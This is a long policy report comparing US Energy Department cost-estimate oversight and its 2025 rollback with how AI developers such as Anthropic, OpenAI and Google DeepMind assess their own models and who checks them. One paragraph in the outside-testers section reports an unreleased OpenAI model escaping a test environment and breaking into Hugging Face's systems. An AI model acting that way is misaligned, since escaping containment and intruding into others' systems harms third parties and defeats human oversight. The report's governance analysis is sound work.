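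The Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009 replaced the old cost office with a stronger one, now called Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Effectiveness of the Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation* (2023) compared programmes approved in the ten years before the act with those approved in the ten years after. Median cost growth fell from 27% to 3%. The Biden administration credited the office with this improvement when opposing a House proposal to change the office's role, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2024 NDAA*.

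The comparison is less favourable than it looks. The newer programmes' costs had had less time to grow, and a programme approved in 2018 might still be years from full production. Half of the programmes also had cost growth above the 3% median, possibly far above it. The act changed other parts of the buying process too, and the number of civilian analysts in the office fell by 15% between 2011 and 2021. Finally, the Defense Department was reporting on the success of its own office, after a House committee had complained that the office was not always transparent. The figures may still be right, but a study from outside the department would be better.

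The typical gap between the office's estimates and the services' also fell, from 6.9% to 2.1%. The department presented this as a sign of better estimating, which it might be if the services had adopted the office's methods and data. The lower cost growth gives some support to that view. But the gap would also shrink if the independent estimators had come to share the services' assumptions. In the 2005 study, the most useful warnings came from large disagreements. An independent estimate that almost always agrees with the first can reassure officials but rarely gives them a reason to change their minds.

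The office doesn't make every independent estimate itself. The Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* says the office "conducts or approves" them, so another part of the department may do the work. To judge how independent a particular estimate was, a reader needs to know who made it.

### When outside figures were also too low

Outside experts can miss most of an overrun. In December 2005, the project's estimate for Hanford's waste treatment plant was $10.5 billion. The *Comprehensive Review of the Hanford Waste Treatment Plant Estimate at Completion* raised this to $11.3 billion, including $1 billion, based on a RAND study, for problems that nobody could yet identify. Without that allowance, the review's figure would have been lower than the project's.

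The estimate has since reached $18.5 billion, even without the section for the most radioactive waste, so the reviewers had found less than a tenth of the increase. Later inflation and redesign explain some of the rest. The reviewers started from the project's estimate instead of making their own, which may have kept their figure low. Their most useful correction seems to have come from research on other projects.

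The Uranium Processing Facility had two rounds of independent estimates, with very different results. In 2013, when the official estimate was at most $6.5 billion, the Defense Department's cost office estimated $10–12 billion. The office thought the total could reach $19 billion if funding shortages and technical problems delayed construction, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Rising cost of the Uranium Processing Facility in the United States* (2013).

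The office's estimate can't be checked against an actual cost, because it was for an earlier design, a single large building that NNSA abandoned the following year. But the smaller project that replaced it now has a baseline of $10.35 billion, which reaches the bottom of the office's range. This suggests that $6.5 billion was far too low for the original plan.

The replacement also had independent estimates before the department approved the project's $6.5 billion baseline in March 2018. Project slides from the Department of Energy (2018) list both an outside review and an independent cost estimate, and planning for them began a year before the reviewers visited the site. GAO later confirmed that NNSA had obtained independent estimates for the four largest parts of the facility, each costing more than $100 million. NNSA used them to negotiate with the contractor and set the baseline.

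The baseline still turned out to be $3.85 billion too low. If the independent estimates were well above the baseline, NNSA had a warning and didn't fully act on it, as with the Salt Waste Processing Facility. If they were close to the baseline, the independent teams missed the problem too. The teams would have had little chance of finding it if they had accepted the planners' overoptimistic assumption about workers' productivity.

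## Which oversight worked, and why was it repeatedly withdrawn?

The Office of Science has the department's best record, and it runs its physics laboratories through the same kind of site contract that NNSA uses. GAO put the whole department's contract management on its High Risk List in 1990 but removed the Office of Science in January 2009. Officials credited the office's success largely to frequent reviews by experts from outside each project. In March 2025 the Secretary of Energy ordered cuts in the department's requirements for such reviews. The department had also relaxed its controls on cost estimates in the 1990s, and later admitted it had probably gone too far.

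### Seventeen reviews instead of one

In 2008 GAO examined 42 Office of Science projects from fiscal years 2003 to 2007. Of the 27 that had finished, 24 had met their original cost targets. GAO counted a target as met if the final cost was less than 10% above it. By the same test, at least nine of NNSA's 16 large projects would have failed in 2025.

The department's rules called for one or two internal reviews during a typical project. The Office of Science held many more, with panels of up to 30 specialists from its other sites and laboratories. The office's handbook told the panels to examine the basis of the cost estimate, the contingency and the purchasing plans, and to check what the project team had done about earlier criticisms. NNSA's reviewers, by contrast, criticized the assumptions behind one plant's estimate four times in two years.

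The United States contributed three projects, worth $531 million, to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. The rules required one internal review of each, but the office held 17. According to managers of the two detector projects, the first review found that the teams had set aside too little money for unexpected problems, and the panel told them to raise their estimates. All three projects finished, or were about to finish, within 2% of their committed cost. The higher estimates gave the department a better forecast before it committed the money, though they didn't make the projects cheaper.

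GAO also credited the office's leaders. In 2002 the head told staff to finish every project on time and within budget. When the expected cost of a fusion experiment at Princeton rose by 91%, the head asked an advisory committee whether the project should continue. A manager at another laboratory said headquarters officials were "breathing down our necks".

### Better oversight or easier projects?

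The Office of Science's projects were much smaller than NNSA's. GAO studied 12 of the 42 in detail, and those 12 made up about $2.9 billion, or 75% of the total value. The average project therefore cost

2.9 ÷ 0.75 ÷ 42 ≈ $0.09 billion, or about $90 million.

The 16 NNSA projects had baselines averaging almost $900 million in 2025. Inflation explains only part of the gap between these and the Office of Science's projects. The Office of Science's list also included routine jobs, such as replacing heating and air-conditioning equipment for $7.2 million, and few of its projects handle materials as dangerous as plutonium or enriched uranium.

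Scientific projects are also easier to scale back. To stay within its budget, the team building the Spallation Neutron Source, a research facility in Tennessee costing more than $1 billion, dropped several items and supplied five scientific instruments instead of the ten in its baseline. The Inspector General thought this compromised the facility's purpose. The office replied that the five were better instruments and that it had never promised ten. GAO could not settle the dispute because the project's goals were too vague. NNSA has less freedom to drop part of a uranium plant if the weapons programme needs it.

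GAO got its data from the laboratories themselves because it did not fully trust the department's project database. The officials who praised the reviews also worked for the organizations whose performance GAO was judging. GAO had no group of similar projects with fewer reviews, so it could not measure how much the reviews had helped.

The rest of the department later gave peer review a rough test. In 2011 the department reported that it had begun holding peer reviews more often, and its project order later required them at least once a year after CD-2 for projects of $100 million or more. NNSA's overruns continued. NNSA said it was late to discover cost growth at the Uranium Processing Facility partly because its supervision of the contractor was weak and the performance data were unreliable. Peer reviewers can't easily find an overrun that doesn't show up in the project's own data.

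The Office of Science has also had trouble with some large projects, including DUNE, an experiment that will send neutrinos from Fermilab in Illinois to a detector in South Dakota. In 2020 the science policy news service FYI reported that DUNE's expected civil construction costs had risen by $300 million. DOE (2026) acknowledged in slides from May that the project's total cost needed to rise again. The same slides show how a project can keep to its baseline while the government pays more. Two detector upgrades for the Large Hadron Collider will have received their full $200 million each by fiscal year 2027, but the office expects to need another $25 million for each from its operations budget, partly to finish promised equipment.

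The reviews probably improved the office's estimates, since panels found specific omissions early enough for teams to correct them. But much of the office's advantage over NNSA probably comes from its projects, which are smaller, involve fewer nuclear hazards and can be cut more freely.

### Rules made and unmade

After GAO criticized the department in 1982 for giving contractors too little guidance, the department adopted a cost-estimating policy. The policy put a headquarters office in charge of estimating and required it to make independent estimates. It also required written procedures for the contractors and for the officials who reviewed their work. Most of the projects in GAO's 1980–1996 count still exceeded their original estimates, so the policy did not solve the problem, although some of those estimates predated the policy.

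The department withdrew the policy in the mid-1990s as part of a government-wide management reform. According to GAO, the replacement covered managing buildings and equipment over their lifetimes and contained nothing specific about estimating. A 1997 estimating guide remained, but it assigned duties to offices that no longer existed. When GAO visited projects for its 2010 report, one federal manager was still using the cancelled policy to supervise a contractor.

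The department restored some controls after setting up a project management office in 1999 and issuing its first project order in 2000. It never fully carried out a 2002 plan for a group of cost engineers. In 2004 a team drafted a new estimating guide, but one member told GAO that senior support had "evaporated" just before the team could submit it for approval. Staff kept sharing the draft informally.

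The staff study begun in late 2007 to help the department leave GAO's High Risk List also named weak independent estimating as a main reason for missed budgets. Staff blamed this on a lack of policy, skilled estimators and data on past costs. In 2008 the department created the Office of Cost Analysis, whose estimate for the Salt Waste Processing Facility was much closer to the final cost than the project team's.

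The new office wanted to require independent estimates of major projects, but it could not get enough support within the department and dropped the requirement from its draft policy. House appropriators, who help set the department's budget, objected to creating a new office for work that the project management office already did. They told the department to move the new office's staff into the project management office, and the department refused. GAO also wanted to combine the overlapping functions, but suggested that the estimators report directly to the Secretary, as their counterparts at the Defense Department did.

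GAO told a Senate subcommittee that by May 2013 the department had disbanded the Office of Cost Analysis without issuing the policy. GAO gave no reason, but the appropriators' objections may have contributed. Those objections had some merit, because two headquarters teams had examined the Salt Waste project within weeks of each other. But the department could have merged the teams and still issued a policy on estimating. Instead it relied on the optional guide that GAO criticized in 2014.

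In 2010 the department rejected GAO's advice to require independent estimates at CD-3, just before construction, and agreed to them only if a project looked risky or senior officials asked for one. Congress has required independent estimates since 2011 through annual funding acts, which withhold approval money at both CD-2 and CD-3 until someone has made one.

In 2009, while the departmental policy was stalled, NNSA adopted its own rule requiring independent estimates of its largest projects at CD-2. Federal law now makes NNSA's Office of Cost Estimating and Program Evaluation responsible for the independent estimates and cost reviews that Congress requires of the agency. NNSA can therefore reorganize its other reviewers more easily than it can stop making these estimates.

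### The March 2025 memorandum

The latest attempt to reduce oversight began with the laboratories. When department headquarters asked for ideas to make them more efficient, all 17 laboratory directors replied in a joint letter, according to *DOE Eases Regulation of National Labs* (Zhang, 2025). They proposed exempting projects below about $300 million from the department's review process. John Wagner, who chairs the directors' council, said some laboratories had wanted similar changes since before 2020.

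Energy Secretary Chris Wright agreed. On 21 March 2025, *Strengthening National Laboratory Efficiency and Mission Execution* (Wright, 2025) raised the limit for delegating authority over laboratory projects from $50 million to $300 million. For projects between $300 million and $1 billion, the department would require its own independent reviews only at certain critical decisions, as long as the project continued to perform well. Projects above $1 billion would keep all their existing requirements.

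The first change lets the site contractor that writes an estimate also decide, through its laboratory director, whether the estimate is good enough. The second would remove the requirement for annual peer reviews, because they do not take place at critical decisions. For the imaginary $680 million X-ray facility, officials could still ask for a peer review if they were worried, but would no longer have to hold one each year. The second change would therefore cut back the kind of review that officials had credited for the Office of Science's success.

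The memorandum could affect up to 66 of the 80 active projects that GAO counted in January 2026. Of those 66, 41 had estimates of $300 million or less and 25 had estimates between $300 million and $1 billion. The other 14 projects include the Uranium Processing Facility and most of the department's other very large projects, so the rules did not change where a single overrun could cost the most.

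Wagner told Zhang that extra approvals make sense for a complicated machine but add little to a new office building, and that "$50 million doesn't buy what it used to". Inflation can't explain a sixfold increase, because even at 5% a year, prices would take about 37 years to rise that much. Complexity is the better argument, but cost is a poor measure of it. The Office of Science has delegated authority for some ordinary buildings and also for a $272 million upgrade that doubles an accelerator's power.

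Officials in the Office of Science gave GAO a stronger reason, which was that laboratory directors already reviewed the documents they sent to federal officials for approval, so a second approval could add delay without adding information. Federal staff could spend the time they saved on projects in trouble. NNSA officials also complained about reviews that were badly coordinated or produced unclear advice. The director of Los Alamos expected the changes to save tens of millions of dollars there.

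Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the subcommittees that fund the department, disagreed and asked GAO to investigate. They pointed out that projects making up 53% of the department's portfolio were missing their cost or schedule targets. That figure supports close supervision, but it doesn't establish that the reviews Wright proposed to cut were preventing overruns.

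### What the offices did with their new freedom

The Office of Science delegated more selectively than the memorandum required. In April 2025 it delegated authority over 20 projects, but kept authority over another eight below $300 million for reasons such as staff shortages, poor performance, unsettled plans and nuclear hazards. The office can take authority back if a project gets into trouble, and the laboratories must still report costs and progress.

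The immediate effect on estimates was also limited. By January 2026, 15 of the 20 projects had started construction and one had finished, so only four still needed a baseline. The delegation will matter more for future projects, where directors can approve the original figure.

One of those four, a project to modernize utilities and other infrastructure at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, had an estimated cost of $169–386 million, and the top of that range is well above the $300 million limit. Basing the limit on estimated cost also gives laboratories a new reason to estimate low, since the director may be able to approve a project estimated at $290 million, while one estimated at $310 million would go to Washington. Nothing suggests that Berkeley has done this, but the department will need to watch for it among its contractors.

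NNSA applied the memorandum to its weapons plants as well as its laboratories. But its lawyers advised that only federal officials may approve critical decisions, so it did not plan to delegate any of its 13 projects below the limit. The Office of Science has given contractor employees that authority, so two parts of the same department are acting on different views of who may hold it.

NNSA was more willing to cut reviews. In September 2025 it obtained permission to combine some critical decisions. Before most of them, it needed to hold only the independent reviews that the law requires. Officials could still order other reviews, for example if a project was performing badly. NNSA said it had begun work on these changes before Wright's memorandum.

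### GAO's reply

In July 2026 GAO concluded that it was too early to know whether the changes had saved money or caused harm. It warned that fewer reviews could make estimates less reliable and delay the discovery of problems. Staff would also have fewer chances to learn from other projects, because the department uses peer reviews to train its managers.

GAO's main criticism was that nobody had decided how to judge the results. The Office of Science had not estimated how much time or money delegation would save, and did not plan to. Both the Office and NNSA intended to rely on the annual evaluations that determine each contractor's fee. Those evaluations cover one site at a time, so they can't show whether the policy works across the department.

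The missing figures matter because a review can be worthwhile even if it is expensive. If each annual review of the X-ray facility cost $2 million, including staff time and delays, reviews over an eight-year project would cost $16 million, or 2.4% of the $680 million baseline. They would pay for themselves if they reduced the expected final cost by more than that. The directors may be right that many reviews cost more than they save, but the department changed its policy without evidence on either the costs or the savings.

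The department accepted GAO's recommendations and promised to compare streamlined projects with similar traditional ones by 30 September 2027. A simple comparison would favour streamlining. The Office of Science kept control of some projects because they were already performing poorly, so the delegated ones would probably do better even if delegation had no effect. Many new projects will also be unfinished in 2027. A fairer test would randomly assign projects of similar size and difficulty to the two systems, or at least compare them from their first estimates to completion.

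The department issued its new project order on 5 August 2026, less than three weeks after GAO's report, without waiting for that evidence. Eight days later it announced a wider revision of its operating rules. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) reports that the department revised or cancelled about 58 directives in the first phase. DOE's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) defends the changes by citing three decades of recommendations, including some from GAO, to simplify the department's rules.

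In November 2026 lawmakers asked the acting Inspector General to investigate the wider revision, in a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). They asked whether contractors had proposed or drafted the new wording, and whether the changes would make cost overruns harder to detect early. Contractors are worth consulting because they know which rules waste their time, but they also benefit from lighter supervision, which is why the lawmakers asked about their influence.

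### The checks that needed Congress

When GAO examined the memorandum, it found that for projects of $300 million or less, only the independent reviews required by law would necessarily remain. The department could drop the others by changing its own order. The main thresholds now in force come from three sources:

| Requirement | Projects covered | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by the Deputy Secretary, unless delegated | Above $1 billion | The department |
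| Approval by an Under Secretary, unless delegated | $300 million to $1 billion | The department |
| Approval by a more junior official or, in some cases, a laboratory director | Below $300 million | The department |
| Independent estimate before CD-2 and CD-3 | Above $100 million | Congress, in each annual funding act |
| Independent estimate before CD-1 and CD-2 | New NNSA nuclear facilities above $500 million | Congress, by changing permanent law |
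| Independent project review before CD-0, CD-1 and CD-2 | Defence-funded NNSA projects above $500 million | Congress, by changing permanent law |

Under the previous order, the Deputy Secretary's authority began at $750 million and an Under Secretary's at $100 million.

Legal requirements lasted longer partly because the people who found them burdensome could not repeal them. Reviews take staff time every year, and nobody can be certain that a review prevented a particular overrun. A department under pressure to work faster will therefore often find reasons to cut them. Congress bears less of the daily burden and has to find the money when estimates prove too low. It can also refuse to fund a project until the department obtains an independent estimate.

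The law requires only that someone make the estimate. Officials may still approve a lower figure, as they did at the Salt Waste Processing Facility. The $100 million rule also depends on Congress renewing it each year, and it does not cover many smaller projects. Ten of the 20 projects that the Office of Science delegated had estimates below $100 million. For new projects below that amount, the office's own policy determines whether anyone outside the laboratory checks the cost before the director approves it.

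## What do AI developers judge for themselves today, and who checks them?

Leading AI developers set their own danger thresholds, test their own models and decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. As of December 2026, laws in Europe and California require the largest developers to explain how they do this. Outsiders also test many of the most capable models, but no European or American law requires a developer to get an outsider's approval before releasing a model.

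At the Energy Department, the checks that lasted longest were those that only Congress could remove. Most checks on AI developers come from the companies' own safety frameworks, which the companies can rewrite. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that they share features such as trying to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing, a timetable for testing and some form of oversight, but that each company has its own approach.

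### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, sets four capability thresholds for the company's Claude models. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and the second if it could replace the rare specialists needed to develop new ones. The third covers AI systems relied on so heavily that they could plausibly sabotage important work, and the fourth covers models that automate research, especially AI research.

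Anthropic defines the fourth threshold most precisely. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81. Anthropic has to estimate how much progress a normal year would have brought. In February, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling out that a model had crossed an earlier version of this threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It revised the definition in April and July 2026.

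Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and appoints some of its directors.

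The board and the trust normally learn of the decision after it is made. They have to approve the report only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already create. Anthropic's board can overrule its chief executive, as in any company, but the policy gives no outsider a veto.

Anthropic promises a full external review only if a Risk Report meets two conditions. The report must cover a model that Anthropic believes has crossed the research automation threshold, and the public version must leave out information that a reasonable outside researcher would need to judge the risk. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model is below the threshold, it is not obliged to get the external review that could catch the mistake. The main protection against this is the trust, which has been able to request a review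 of any report since April 2026.

The terms of the review are fairly strong. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. They see the report with almost nothing removed and have 30 days to comment. They may publish criticism of the report and of Anthropic's conduct if they leave out confidential details. These reviewers would be more independent than the firm that the light source contractor hired to estimate its construction costs.

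However, the review can come too late to affect the decision. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it, after the chief executive has approved it. Anthropic says it hopes to move the review earlier. The policy gives reviewers answers to some of their questions but doesn't promise them access to the model for their own tests. The process therefore resembles what the Energy Department calls an independent cost review more than an independent cost estimate.

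About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check of whether it followed its own procedures. The check has the same limitation as an incurred-cost audit, because Anthropic could follow every procedure and still misjudge the risk.

Anthropic publishes a redacted version of its Risk Report and discloses each redaction. At least 200 employees see the full report, and staff can anonymously report breaches of the policy.

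### What changed in version 3.0

Until February 2026, Anthropic had committed to keeping the risk from its models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 replaced this commitment with two lists, one of measures Anthropic plans to take on its own and one of stricter measures that it thinks the whole industry should take but won't promise to take alone. Anthropic argued that if a careful company paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development and the world might be less safe.

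The staff member who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organization GovAI, is more mixed. GovAI valued the Risk Reports but noted that they still depend largely on self-reporting, and it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It also thought the company should be honest about its constraints rather than retain commitments it would not follow.

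Both points are reasonable, but the change shows how little a voluntary commitment can guarantee. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. Most of the later changes were small, and one gave the trust its new powers over external review. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

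### OpenAI's thresholds and safety cases

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has two overlapping frameworks. One of them, the *Preparedness Framework* from April 2025, contains the company's own rules. A model that reaches a "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches a "Critical" threshold also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards. Senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

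When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could require further safeguards and even halt a release. The committee is still part of OpenAI, but its authority is one of the few internal checks that the company can't drop by editing its framework.

OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It sets three tiers of increasing danger for hacking, weapons and loss of control over a model. OpenAI has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation, such as election interference, and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release.

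OpenAI decides in advance which test scores would suggest a model has reached a new tier. A low score can help rule the tier out, but a high score doesn't prove the model has reached it. Staff therefore also consider expert opinion, attacks by human testers and sometimes outside evaluations before making an overall judgement.

Two of OpenAI's rules should make it less likely to underestimate risk. The company treats a model's best test performance as the minimum it can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. It has also treated some models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. These rules are similar to adding contingency to a cost estimate, except that OpenAI gives no confidence level, so outsiders can't tell how large the margin is.

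Both companies also measure some dangers against a fixed point in the past. OpenAI asks how much more a model would help a novice than the tools available in 2021, and for some weapons expertise, Anthropic's baseline is a world that had only the AI models of 2023. If they always compared new models with last year's, each one might look only slightly more dangerous.

In August 2026 OpenAI said that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. The company also began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. This shows that a developer will sometimes reach an inconvenient conclusion about its own model. But OpenAI was also revising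 the framework while it decided what the framework required of Astra.

It is also unclear who now does the work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power already rely on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI would like the documents to be full safety cases, but calls that an "aspirational north star" because models' new abilities are hard to predict.

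OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed Japanese news summary, reports that the Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions and that the board committee oversees them.

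OpenAI adds third-party tests only at the last stage, before public release, and only for its most capable models. By then, its staff may have been using the model for real work, and the model may have had access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI describes the move from research to staff use as a large change in risk. Outsiders would have to test the model one stage earlier, before staff use it, to check the decision that first exposes the world to it.

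### Google DeepMind

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* works in much the same way. The company calls its thresholds critical capability levels and sets lower alert levels meant to give warning before a model becomes dangerous. Internal councils review the company's response. Google DeepMind says it aims to inform the government if a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious risk that the company has not dealt with.

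| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds? | Management, with board approval | The company | The company |
| Who runs the tests? | Staff, with some outside tests | Staff, with outside tests of the most capable models | Mainly staff |
| Who decides that a model has crossed one? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Management, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Management and internal councils |
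| Who can overrule them? | The board; the trust's approval is needed in some cases | The board's safety committee | More senior management |
| What do outsiders see? | System cards and redacted Risk Reports | System cards and selected incident reports | Model cards and safety reports |

### What the law requires

The European Union goes furthest. Its AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the most serious risks of their most capable models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on each of these models before putting it on the market.

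Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, with two main exceptions. They don't need to if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and could not find suitable evaluators. The second exception may matter in practice, because few organizations can do this work.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A company that breaks the rules or supplies misleading information, whether deliberately or through negligence, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be

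0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. According to TensorFeed, its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how much third parties were involved, though a developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by disclosing that.

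SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to the law's full duties. A careless assessment can be unlawful if it leads to an unreasonable public statement or if the developer ignored its own framework. But a vague framework is easier to follow than a precise one, and a vague statement is harder to prove false. The law may therefore discourage developers from publishing numbers that others could check later.

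New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments, it closely follows California's law, so it too relies on disclosure and doesn't require outside assessment. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

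| Law | Outside assessment | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Compulsory for signatories, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Developers must disclose how far they used it | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers must disclose how far they used it | $1 million, then $3 million |

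Congress has passed no comparable law. It has several bills to consider, and a draft by Anthropic drew criticism when it became public in October 2026. OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do and, until Congress acts, supports two California bills on independent safety assessment and on standards for AI auditors.

### The outside testers

Governments, non-profits and specialist firms test developers' models. They differ in who pays them and what they can publish, but nearly all depend on the developer for access.

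The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies, so developers don't pay for their work. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US institute, then under an earlier name, access to important new models before and after release. These agreements are voluntary, and neither institute received a legal right to enter a company and test whatever it wanted. Both keep some results confidential because details of a model's dangerous abilities could help criminals. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to strengthen public institutions' ability to test models before release, which suggests OpenAI also finds the present arrangements inadequate.

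METR doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has used free model access and computing credits. For its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR had access to the model for about four weeks before release. It worked under a confidentiality agreement and received more background information than usual, including answers to questions about the model's training. In return, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report before METR published it. Other evaluators face a similar tradeoff, because testers who learn more about a model usually have less freedom to talk about it.

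METR has since had a different role, investigating an incident after it happened. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit organization, published their own investigations, as 日本時事新聞 reported. Like a study of why a project overran, these investigations can improve later assessments, but they came after the damage.

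Developers also hire firms to test for particular dangers, such as hacking or deception. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it offered to pay all its outside assessors, that some declined, and that payment never depended on the result. It also reviews what they publish for confidentiality and accuracy. Keeping payment independent of the result prevents the most obvious conflict of interest, but assessors still have a reason to stay on good terms with a client who can choose someone else next time. Anthropic recognises this problem by excluding reviewers whose income depends entirely on companies like itself.

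| Outside check | Who pays | Who grants access | Time | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK and US government institutes | Taxpayers | The developer, by agreement | Varies by model | Some results stay confidential |
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5 | METR's donors | OpenAI | About four weeks | Needed OpenAI's approval |
| OpenAI's hired assessors | Usually OpenAI | OpenAI | Varies by model | After OpenAI's review |
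| Review of an Anthropic Risk Report | Not specified | Anthropic; the trust approves the reviewer | 30 days | Free, except for confidential details |

Nothing in the table is equivalent to the independent cost estimates that Congress requires of the Energy Department. The EU code comes closest because it makes independent tests compulsory for the companies that sign it, but the developer still chooses the evaluator. At the Energy Department, the site contractor can't prevent an independent estimate by withholding its drawings.

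### The companies' case for judging themselves

Developers have good reasons to do much of the work themselves. They know their models best. Elicitation takes skill and computing power, and an outsider with four weeks and an unfamiliar model may miss an ability that the developer's staff would find. An independent test could then give a lower estimate of the danger than the developer's own. Anthropic also points out that no well-established organizations or procedures exist for the kind of review it wants, and describes its own reviews as an experiment.

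The second reason is speed. In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance because the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve each change. If a regulator took a year to approve a test, the models it was meant for would be out of use by then. But speed is a weaker argument against outside review in general, since evaluators can work alongside the developer's staff during the weeks of testing that already take place before a release.

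Security is the third. Each additional person with access to an unreleased model, or to a description of how it could help build a weapon, might leak it. In July Anthropic stopped promising to show its unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, partly because the company was growing. But it is still willing to show external reviewers almost complete versions, so it evidently thinks the risk is manageable with a few carefully chosen people.

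These reasons justify having developers run tests, but they are less convincing for giving developers the final word. Anthropic thinks that third parties should ultimately decide which companies have to make a case for their models' safety and whether each case is good enough. For some dangers, someone else can test the model better than its developer can. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody outside a classified setting can fully study whether a model helps with nuclear weapons, because much of the necessary knowledge is secret. Government specialists have that knowledge, and many of them work at the Energy Department's weapons laboratories.

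## Do AI developers understate their own risks?

The comparison with the Energy Department is most useful if AI developers' assessments tend to be wrong in the same direction as the cost estimates. GAO could check the department's estimates against final costs. No one can check AI risk assessments the same way, because the worst harms have not happened, and a year without them is little evidence of how likely they are. But outsiders have checked parts of some assessments, and developers have later corrected others.

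### Errors that can cancel out

A developer may underrate what its model can do, overrate the safeguards around it, or misjudge the harm that would follow if someone got past them. Suppose a developer expects 1,000 people a year to seek a model's help with a weapon. It thinks its filters will let 1% of them through, and that the model would give each of those a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. It therefore expects

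1,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.01 attacks a year,

or one a century. Now suppose the filters really let 10% through, but only 50 people try. The expected number is 50 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.005, or one every two centuries. The developer overrated its filters tenfold and still overestimated the risk by a factor of two. A failed safeguard therefore doesn't prove that the whole assessment was too low. Nor does caution about a model's abilities prove that its safeguards work.

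### What the models can do

Poor testing usually makes a model look weaker than it is. In 2024 Meta published results for a set of software-hacking problems on which the best score was 0.05 out of 1. Google's security researchers then raised the best score to 1.00 by giving models a debugger, a tool for reading code and more attempts (*Project Naptime*, 2024). Neither company was deciding whether to release a model, so these results don't show that developers miss as much of a model's ability in their own safety tests.

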